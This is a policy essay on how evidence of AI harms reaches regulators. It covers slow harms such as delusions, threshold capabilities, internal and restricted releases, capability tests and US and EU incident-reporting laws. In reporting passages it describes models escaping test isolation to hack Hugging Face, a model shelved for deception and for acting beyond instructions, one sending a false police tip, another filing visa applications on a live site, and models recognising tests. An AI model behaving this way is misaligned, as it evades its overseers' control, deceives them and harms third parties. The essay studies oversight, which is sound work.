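The trial's main weakness is that it covered only one school, one subject and four sessions. It showed that students learned less of the new material, but not that they lost existing skills. Over a few years, students might learn to use the tool better, or they might fall further behind as each topic builds on the last. The trial was quick for this kind of research, with a working paper in July 2024 and journal publication in 2025, but by then ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o.

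### Slow harms that remain conjecture

The evidence on delusions consists mostly of individual cases. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports, most involving ChatGPT. The chatbot had validated the delusions in almost half of the cases, and the median duration of use was 12 months. The long duration may mean that the risk grows with use, or only that many people who filed reports had been using chatbots for about a year. Without systematic reporting, nobody can calculate how common the problem is or how often a chatbot caused it.

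There is even less evidence about gradual changes in what people believe. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) lists these changes alongside reduced mental effort and emotional harm as risks of prolonged chatbot use. These risks are plausible. In *Tailored to you*, people felt closer to a chatbot and told it more as the sessions went on, whichever version they used. But feeling close to a chatbot is not a harm, and the study did not establish that closeness caused people to disclose more.

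The effects of growing up with AI are conjecture for a simpler reason. A child who was six when ChatGPT launched is now about ten, so nobody can yet know how that child will reason or form relationships as an adult. As with the slow signals in the formal models, the lack of observed harm so far is almost no evidence of safety.

### What happened when Facebook opened college by college

Facebook's gradual release made it possible to measure a slow harm. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then admitted other colleges one group at a time, before opening to the general public in September 2006. Students needed an email address from an admitted college to join, and by September 2005 about 85 percent of students at those colleges had a profile.

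Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used the staggered dates to estimate Facebook's effect. Suppose college A gets Facebook in autumn 2004 and college B a year later. Between spring 2004 and spring 2005, the share of students with depression rises from 25 to 29 percent at A and from 24 to 26 percent at B. These figures are invented. College B shows what was happening to students without Facebook, a rise of 2 points, so the estimated effect at A is 4 − 2 = 2 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. For many colleges, and leaving out the adjustments for student and college characteristics, the equation is

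Y = α_g + δ_t + βF.

Y is a student's mental health score, with higher numbers meaning worse health. The term α_g captures lasting differences between groups of colleges, and δ_t captures changes that affect every college at time t. F is 1 if the college has Facebook and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of Facebook's arrival.

The researchers combined the dates Facebook launched at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a national student health survey from 2000 to 2008. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job. This is equivalent to depression rising from 25 to 27 percent of students. The harm appeared to grow with exposure over up to two and a half years, so a trial lasting a few weeks might have understated it.

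The estimate depends on the assumption that, without Facebook, mental health would have followed parallel trends at the different colleges. Facebook admitted more selective colleges earlier, and students at the earliest ones had worse mental health to begin with. The method removes such differences if they are constant, but not if mental health trends already differed between colleges. Braghieri and colleagues checked for diverging trends before Facebook arrived and tested the result with several other methods. Their finding concerns an early version of Facebook and relies on students' own reports, but it is much better evidence than a comparison between people who chose to join and people who didn't.

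The comparison was possible only while some colleges were still waiting, a period that ended by about 2006. The study's last survey was from spring 2008. The basic method was already standard in economics, so somebody could have published a similar result within a year or two. The study appeared in November 2022, by which time more than half of the world's population had a social media account.

Nobody had the job of collecting the evidence. Facebook released its service in stages because it had limited server capacity and wanted to seem exclusive, and because the site worked better when its users already knew one another. College health professionals had designed the survey in the late 1990s for their own purposes, and it had no questions about social media. The researchers had to reconstruct the launch date at 675 of the 775 colleges from old copies of Facebook's front page in the Wayback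 Machine, an online archive. After spring 2005, those copies were too infrequent to use. The survey's questions stayed the same from 2000 to 2008, then changed so much that later answers were hard to compare with earlier ones.

OpenAI's releases give researchers less evidence. Some colleges waited a year or more for access to Facebook, but ChatGPT was open to the general public from the start. As with the lawsuits, this leaves researchers without a group still waiting for access to compare with users.

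## Capabilities that have not been released

Successive AI models differ in what they can do, so a harm may be missing from the record because no released model could cause it, no matter how many people used those models or for how long. By contrast, every college that joined Facebook got roughly the same website, so what happened at the first ones was a fair guide to what would happen at the rest.

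### Reasoning from one model to the next

Iterative deployment relies on the inference that if people used the last system without serious harm, a somewhat more capable one will probably be manageable too. Developers also reason this way in their safety assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists "experience with prior models" among the expectations behind its assessment of sabotage risk, the danger that a model with access to an organisation's systems will tamper with them.

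The inference is sound if risk changes smoothly with capability. Each release then brings only a little more trouble than the last, and small incidents come before large ones. It fails for a harm that requires a capability above some threshold. Let µ be the probability that models above the threshold would cause the harm, and suppose that every model released so far is below it. Nobody will have observed the harm yet, whether or not the stronger models are dangerous, so the chance of a clean record is 1 in both cases. Bayes' rule gives

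(µ × 1) / (µ × 1 + (1 − µ) × 1) = µ.

The clean record does not change the estimate, whether it covers a thousand conversations or a trillion. It may also be that nobody knows which release will be the first above the threshold.

A threshold can arise even when a model improves steadily. Suppose breaking into a well-defended network takes 20 consecutive steps, and failing any one of them ends the attempt.

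| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Raising a model's success rate per step from 70 to 80 percent would hardly change the number of successful break-ins, but raising it from 80 to 90 percent would multiply the number by ten. The real increase would be more gradual, because attackers can often retry a failed step. Officials would get almost no warning from counting break-ins, but they could see the model improving by measuring its success at individual steps. Experience with a model before it reaches a dangerous threshold is therefore useful mainly when someone measures the skills the harm requires, which seldom happens in ordinary use of a product.

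### Sudden jumps and steady trends

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how fast a capability can appear. The test consists of interactive mini-games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by exploring. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the test's designers, describes the aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI". When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1 percent. By November, on the standard setup, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent. An official's accurate March assessment of how well AI could handle an unfamiliar environment would have been badly out of date by November.

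The March scores also did not indicate how near the change was, because a model that is about to succeed and one that is years away can both score close to zero. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the previous version of the test, explains that scores below 5 percent are generally not meaningful, because lucky pattern-matching can produce them. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on that version in May 2025. Scores on the original version stayed low for even longer, remaining below 20 percent for five years, until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

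A leap in scores doesn't require a leap in ability, however. Statisticians often model the chance of answering a test question correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))),

where θ is the ability of the test-taker and b is the difficulty of the question. Suppose a series of models starts five units below the difficulty of a test and gains one unit a month. Its monthly scores would be 0.7, 1.8, 4.7, 12, 27, 50 and 73 percent. Ability rises at a constant rate throughout, but anyone watching only the scores sees almost nothing for two months and then a rush. The ARC-AGI-3 results are compatible with steady progress of this kind, and several models came out between March and November.

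Anthropic uses a formula from the same family to combine hundreds of tests, taken by about 300 models, into a single index of capability. Until the spring of 2026, its own models had improved at a steady rate on this index. In the period leading up to its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on when the analysts assumed the rate had changed. The error bars are large, and Anthropic did not know whether the faster pace would last.

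Some later evidence points to smoother progress. Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1, a successor, sped up the company's AI research by an amount "in line with current trends". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that an unreleased model stronger than Mythos 5 was a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been. Mythos Preview's own gains were uneven. It did worse than two earlier models on one of Anthropic's biological tests, and the company's overall assessment of the risk from biological weapons hardly changed.

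Mythos Preview's leap was in hacking. In testing, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. OpenAI's "continuous" world is a reasonable description of average capability, but an average is of little use to a regulator worried about one particular ability. The same model can be roughly on trend in biology and far ahead of trend in cybersecurity, and nobody seems able to predict which ability will jump.

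### Internal deployment

A company's staff are usually the first people to use its new model. This internal deployment may come before a release or replace it. Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, and for the first time Anthropic spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before making it widely available to employees. They started using it on 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic published its account of the model on 7 April. Some outside testers, including government organisations, had access before publication, but the general public did not.

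Other models are not intended for release. Axios reports that Anthropic staff heavily use the stronger model, known as Model 2, for coding, generating data and agentic tasks, and that the company has no plans to release it. Anthropic describes it as one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to sell. Outsiders know about it because the company chose to discuss it in its August risk report.

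Employees can learn a lot about how a model behaves by having it work for hours on a hard technical task. When OpenAI did this in limited internal use, it found failures that its tests had missed. But employees' first impressions can be wrong. In the early weeks with Mythos Preview, several people at Anthropic claimed that it had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company followed up each claim, it found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. Some apparent discoveries came from the model carefully following a method that a person had specified.

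Staff also differ from the public in ways that matter for most of the harms in the earlier sections. They don't use the model to defraud strangers, and presumably few rely on it for company. Even if they use it heavily, they won't file enough lawsuits to overwhelm the courts. Internal use therefore provides evidence about what a model can do and whether it follows instructions, but almost none about misuse, mass adoption or effects on vulnerable people.

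A model can cause harm outside the company before it is released. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that models in internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Restricted release

In a restricted release, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they use it for cybersecurity. Such a release shows more than most laboratory tests can about what a model can do for experts working on real software. Because the partners needed to look for flaws, Anthropic's classifiers monitored their requests without blocking them.

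The same arrangement provides very little evidence about how criminals would use the model, because Anthropic had vetted everyone with access. It is also a weak test of safeguards. The company pays outsiders who find ways around its protections and investigates misuse on its service, but it said that for Mythos Preview both programmes would have to rely on generally available models, which were weaker.

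In June, Anthropic tried an intermediate arrangement with its next model, which the company says it released in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and was available only to a few trusted partners.

General use of Fable 5 tests the blocks more than the ability behind them. If the blocks stop 999 of every 1,000 dangerous requests, the public record will contain about a thousandth of the harm that the model could have done without them. A few months with little reported harm might mean that the ability is less dangerous than Anthropic feared, that the blocks work, or that attackers haven't found a way past them yet. Only the first explanation would be reassuring about a rival's open-weight model with the same ability and no blocks. The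 Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that if people can easily get around the safeguards, Fable could pose a national security risk as well.

By November, Anthropic was not satisfied with this approach for its newest models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Amodei separately announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next generation of models. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026)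 reports that no specific incident prompted that delay.

The pause on release is cautious and fits Brundage's argument that delay can be part of iterative deployment. It also means that public use provides no evidence about the models that worry the company. Anthropic presumably has to improve its classifiers with test prompts and traffic from older models. Outsiders have learned that safeguards lag behind capabilities at one leading developer, but they would need the test results to judge by how much, or to compare Anthropic with a competitor that has not paused.

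### Capability tests

When a model has not been released, the main substitute for evidence from public use is a capability test, in which researchers give the model a dangerous task, or a safer one that needs the same skills, and see whether it succeeds. A test can detect a dangerous ability before it harms anyone.

OpenAI's experience in the summer and autumn of 2026 is good evidence that tests can reveal a dangerous capability before it causes harm. In August the company found that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level in the company's safety framework. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding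 each step. Because of these test results, OpenAI required stronger safeguards before release.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but not its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September, hours after *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help.

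OpenAI had judged GPT-6 Astra fit for release only weeks before, but evidently did not reach the same judgment about a model with nearly the same name. This makes it harder to infer from one system whether the next is fit for release. Part of the difference may come from a change in standards, because Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI had introduced new safety practices in August. The company found the fault before customers did, but the public got only a brief description of it and could not see how often the model deceived people or how serious the deceptions were.

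Capability tests become less precise for the strongest models, which can get nearly every question right. In the formula for test scores, the amount that one question reveals about a model's ability is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of answering correctly. This value is 0.25 when the model gets half the questions right, and about 0.01 when it gets 1 percent or 99 percent right. At either extreme, a tester needs about 25 times as many questions to measure the model's ability as precisely. A test is therefore useful for only part of a model family's development, and when progress is fast that part may last a few months.

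Anthropic's Mythos Preview got nearly full marks on almost all the company's cybersecurity tests and on many of its most objective tests in other areas. Anthropic therefore had to rely on the general trend in capability, which it calls noisy and backward-looking, and on reports from its own staff, which it calls subjective. Axios quotes the company as saying that by August it was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

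Failing a test of a dangerous task is also weaker evidence than passing it, because a model that fails may have lacked time, tools or a good prompt. In one outside test of AI research skills, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main ideas in an unpublished project, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, rediscovered two. The testers had severely limited the time available, so Anthropic treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability. The company also admits that late in its evaluation it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

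Models can often recognise a test. In OpenAI's experiment, GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of the conventional tests. Anthropic looks for signs of this inside the model as well as in its answers, but good results become less reassuring as models get better at recognising tests.

These weaknesses are the reason to doubt that tests will catch a sudden jump in ability. A test can catch one only if somebody thought of the ability beforehand, made the test hard enough to register it, and ran it before people started to depend on the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* cites a related problem, "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability", as a reason why a rigorous safety argument is harder to make for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. Tests did catch the jumps in hacking ability in 2026, but developers had been testing for hacking for years, so those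 successes are little evidence that tests would catch an ability nobody has thought to look for.

### Controlled trials

A capability test measures a model by itself, but misuse involves a person, who may misunderstand the model's advice or make mistakes in the lab. A controlled trial can include the person by comparing how well people do a task with and without the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest public trial of this kind in biology, tested whether help from language models improved the performance of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Leading models already outperformed experts on benchmark questions about laboratory procedures and troubleshooting, but benchmarks do not measure manual skill, or whether a beginner knows what to ask and can apply the answer. The researchers registered their design in advance and fixed their statistical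 analysis before learning who was in which group.

In one study, AI made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of tasks. Anyone extrapolating from the benchmarks would probably have predicted a large effect, so the result is valuable evidence that capability tests can exaggerate a danger as well as miss one.

The trial could also have missed a modest benefit. By the rule of thumb for trial size, 153 people in two equal groups are enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.46 standard deviations or more. The participants were also beginners, while experts who assessed Mythos Preview for Anthropic thought it mainly multiplied abilities that people already had.

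Most importantly, the study tested models from mid-2025. Its results appeared in February 2026, the month Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. If AI help matters only above some threshold of capability, a null result with older models has the same weakness as a record of use without harm. It shows that those models were below the threshold for novices at those tasks, but not how far below.

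Developers' own trials can also be too slow, even though developers have early access to their models. Anthropic ran its biological trials of Mythos Preview on a version saved partway through training, because the trials took too long to wait for the final version. To apply the results to the final version, it relied on automated tests to argue that the two were similar in the abilities that mattered.

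### What outsiders have to take on trust

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", each company's researchers had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. The flaws are mathematical, so they were there long before any AI model found them. The companies reported them to the US government, which on 2 December had urged a faster move to newer encryption standards based on different mathematics. Both companies brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

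Governments therefore learned of a serious risk and began to act without any release. No customer had used the capability, and nobody had reported an injury. For a threshold harm, this is the best outcome available, because the only evidence a wide release would have added is of people exploiting the flaws.

The case was unusually easy to handle for several reasons. A mathematical weakness either exists or doesn't, and a competent cryptographer can check it without trusting the company that found it. Two rivals found such weaknesses separately, which makes a false alarm less likely. The new standards already provided a remedy. There is no comparable proof of a tendency to deceive, like that of GPT-6.1 Astra, and no replacement is ready.

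Even here, the public knows little, because the companies have named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three US agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in a notice it alone signed that same day, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Secrecy is reasonable while the flaws remain unfixed, since publishing them would help attackers first. But a bank, or a government that Washington has not briefed, has to decide how much to spend on the problem without knowing how big it is.

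Holding a model back protects people from what it could do, but it leaves a few employees to observe its behavior instead of millions of potential users. When ChatGPT began to flatter its users, anyone could check by typing a question. Anthropic's most direct evidence for its conclusion that AI had not been responsible for the unusual progress behind Mythos Preview came from interviews with its own researchers. Anthropic acknowledged that this was also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would have revealed sensitive research, though it shared more with outside reviewers.

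Those reviewers are a partial remedy, and so are the independent assessors who, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, began working inside the company in November. Both groups can catch a mistaken or misleading account if they see the right model in time. Rules tied to a product launch can miss unreleased models altogether. In June a US executive order asked companies to hand over new models 30 days before general release, but that request does not cover models that are never generally released, such as Model 2.

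The joint statement describes the reports to the US government as prompt. The companies are not publishing exact discovery timelines, so outsiders cannot tell how many weeks or months passed between the first discovery and the first report to an official.

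## How evidence reaches regulators

California already had a law requiring AI companies to report safety incidents when OpenAI's models got out of an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026. State officials concluded that the hack fell below the law's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The brief notes that the public has learned of such incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the firms their agents broke into.

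The hack, the best-known AI incident of the year, reached Californian lawmakers even though the state's reporting law didn't require anybody to report it. By late August, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a tougher bill two years before, ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

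### What the laws require

The law firm DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which follow a common template. The three laws apply to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and place extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act (2024) presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" at a tenth of that amount of computation, and requires the model's provider to report serious incidents. A voluntary 2025 code of practice sets reporting deadlines for the companies that sign it.

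| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What counts | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Closely similar, since a 2026 amendment | The same four kinds | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law |
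| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger to life | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
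| Internal use | Covered | Covered | Covered | Unclear before a model reaches the market |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025 |

In early December 2026, then, only the Californian and European duties bind anybody.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines the four kinds of incident that a developer must report. The first is when somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights (its parameters) and this causes death or injury. The second is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and the third is any harm from a "catastrophic risk" that materializes. The fourth, which does not require injury, is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

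A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

Reporting deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October, and that the police criticised the delay. If an incident goes unnoticed for 60 days, a report is due by day 63 under a 72-hour deadline and by day 75 under California's 15-day deadline, so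 better monitoring would save more time than a stricter deadline.

The penalties are modest. In New York and Illinois, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold.

The states' rules on internal use are more ambitious. Large developers must send officials a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. This rule could cover a system like Anthropic's unreleased Model 2. But the company assesses the risk and writes the summary, so officials get the company's own view of the risk.

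### Harms below the threshold

The definition requires a "single incident", which can exclude harms spread across many users. Suppose a chatbot's bad advice seriously injures one user in five million each year. With 500 million users, that makes 100 injuries a year, twice the number in the definition, but each is a separate incident. They would not qualify even if they all happened on the same afternoon, because giving bad advice is not on the definition's list of what the model must have done.

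The same problem arises with ordinary fraud. If scammers using a chatbot took $500 each from two million people, the losses would total $1 billion. But a person would have directed each scam, so the model would not have acted without human oversight, and the developer would have no obvious single incident to report.

The GPT-4o update that flattered users also fits none of the four kinds, even if a user was harmed by following its advice. The EU's definition is broader here because it includes serious harm to one person's health that an AI system caused indirectly, so a single hospital admission could count. Someone would still have to connect the patient's illness to the chatbot and tell the provider.

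The thresholds also exclude most near-misses. If one in 100 escapes from a test injures somebody, a regulator who hears only of injuries should expect to miss about 99 escapes before the first injury. Reports of those escapes would have let the regulator learn from them before anyone was hurt.

New York nearly had a wider rule. A National Law Review summary of the act before its amendment lists critical failures of technical or administrative controls, the escape of model weights and unauthorised use of a model. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the bill was not specific enough, and in March she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A uniform definition makes compliance easier for companies, but an incident too small to report in California is probably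 also too small to report in the other two states.

The federal government has instead issued voluntary guidance. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had found a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load, and had filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. According to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force responded by declaring that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for it. Three federal agencies then published guidance that defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls.

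The definition applies whether or not anyone outside the company is affected, so the visa applications probably qualify. It excludes cases where an attacker tricked the model. The guidance also has a category for near-misses and provides channels for reporting them to the agencies.

The broadest US definition of an incident comes from a voluntary scheme, while the compulsory laws use narrower ones. GovAI recommends a legal requirement to report near-misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

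All of these rules target the companies that build the largest models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that open models and agents also urgently need independent incident reporting. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a self-spreading program, that adapts its strategy as it moves between devices. The developer of such a model may never learn what someone else's copy has done. Illinois encourages but does not require reports about models below its computing threshold.

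### What happens to a report

A developer's report to Illinois needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The agency and the attorney general must review it. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence a developer must keep. This is a serious weakness when the best evidence is a log on the developer's own servers. The voluntary federal guidance is much more thorough and calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agent did, and an analysis of the root cause.

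GovAI notes that the EU also does not require independent investigations, or require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI notified European officials that something had gone wrong, but no independent party was required to find out why.

Most of what the states learn will stay confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies (DWT, 2025). Illinois has the same arrangement but also requires an annual report with anonymised totals. The first is due by 1 January 2029, two years after the law takes effect.

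California has a working portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports. The page that hosts it, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, does not list the number of reports received. Even a published count of zero would be hard to interpret, because the reporting threshold is so high that there could have been no trouble or dozens of escapes like the one at Hugging Face.

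Illinois might receive fewer reports than its law suggests. A developer can choose to comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent, and that standard need not require any report to Illinois. A single federal recipient would make sense for a national problem, but Illinois would then depend on the federal government to share the information.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, starts from the evidence dilemma and argues for SB 53 as a way to produce evidence. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. Lawmakers can then base later laws on better information. The study calls SB 53 a first step and says California must ensure that the government receives enough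 information about serious incidents.

This is a good argument for disclosure about how companies manage catastrophic risk, which SB 53 requires. It is less convincing for harm to the public, because the law requires companies to report so little of it. Since the study, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, one of its advisers to OpenAI, and another writer to the Californian office that receives the reports. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, but they don't discredit the study.

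Singer and colleagues count how to triage information about incidents among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. Triage is harder because the laws also invite reports from the public. If 10,000 people a year used a state portal and each report took half an hour to read, reading them would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three people's full-time work, before any investigation began. Illinois avoids this problem by making review of reports from the public optional.

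If officials sort reports by severity alone, they will notice a report of a stolen weapon design but rank one about a lonely teenager near the bottom. Grouping similar reports before ranking them would make the teenager's case more likely to be noticed, since 400 mild complaints about the same behaviour may matter more than one alarming anecdote.

### Company disclosures, assessors and employees

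Companies can tell the government more than the law requires, and in 2026 they did. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government. But Hoefer observes that a candid account of what failed, and when engineers knew, is also useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. A company's lawyers may reasonably advise it to write less. GovAI proposes piloting "safe harbor" schemes, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and honestly, though this could leave an injured person with less evidence to use in court.

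Independent assessors inside AI companies offer a partial check on what the companies choose to disclose. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with an arrangement covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

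Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is fair about access, but a bank examiner works for the regulator and cannot be sent away by the bank, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to it. They are still the outsiders most likely to see a control failure in an unreleased model, and officials can at least read what they publish. A requested delay in publication matters most when events move quickly, because a report three months late may describe a model the company has already replaced.

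From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will get unredacted documents and check whether the company follows its own safety framework and the law. The audit could reveal that a company ignored its incident procedures, but not how many customers its products had hurt.

Employees are another source, but the laws protect only some of them. Illinois defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A support worker who notices hundreds of distressed customers presumably doesn't qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to California's law narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to DWT. Illinois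 does more for covered employees, with an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates to the person who reported.

### Databases, newspapers and lawsuits

Public incident databases collect cases from outside the companies. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collects news headlines about AI from around the world. MIT's risk repository labels cases from the AI Incident Database.

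Most entries in these databases are news events. One recent entry concerned the New Orleans police using facial-recognition software that the city had banned, which is more about police conduct than a software error. Officials can use the databases to learn that a kind of harm exists, but not to calculate how common it is, because the number of entries depends on what journalists find interesting.

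Lawsuits can produce much better evidence about a single case. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and quoted his ChatGPT conversations in their complaint. A court can also order a company to hand over internal records that no reporting law covers. But a lawsuit needs a victim or relative who suspects the chatbot played a part, has kept the evidence and can find a lawyer. The case may also settle before the records become public.

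### Collecting reports from users

Enough people complained online about GPT-4o for OpenAI to notice. Dai and colleagues propose a more systematic way to gather such complaints. Anybody affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience to an administrator, which could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. The administrator would combine the reports over time and act when a pattern appeared. Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme like this in mainstream use for AI.

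The model for getting evidence to regulators is VAERS, the American system for reporting bad reactions to vaccines. One report of a heart problem after a vaccination proves little, since some people develop heart problems anyway. But an unusually high number of such reports after one vaccine gives officials a reason to investigate.

A standard calculation in drug safety shows how this could work without knowing how many people use each product. Let a be the number of reports about one chatbot that mention a given harm, and b the number that don't. Let c and d be the same two numbers for all other chatbots. The proportional reporting ratio is

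[a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)].

Suppose 60 of 2,000 reports about one chatbot mention delusions, compared with 200 of 20,000 about the others. The shares are 3 percent and 1 percent, and a ratio of 3 is high enough to investigate.

The ratio can mislead in both directions. A newspaper story linking one chatbot to delusions may prompt its users to report cases that users of other chatbots ignore, inflating its ratio. If every chatbot encourages delusions equally, the ratio is 1 and the harm goes undetected. A regulator would need other evidence to detect harms that all the products share, which may well include emotional dependence.

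Informal reports can still arrive early. Dai and colleagues point to an analysis of a ChatGPT forum, which found that posts about using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. An observer could have noticed this increase almost as it happened, whereas OpenAI named the growth of deeply personal use as a major lesson only after the flattery episode a year later. But the observer could not have told from the posts how common such use was, or whether GPT-4o had caused it.

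They also warn that complaints on social media favour problems that make good posts. A flattering chatbot is funny to screenshot, but people will probably never widely share one of their examples, a tool that transcribes doctors' appointments and makes mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule. A hospital could find the pattern of mistakes by collecting its clinicians' reports.

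### Which harms have a route

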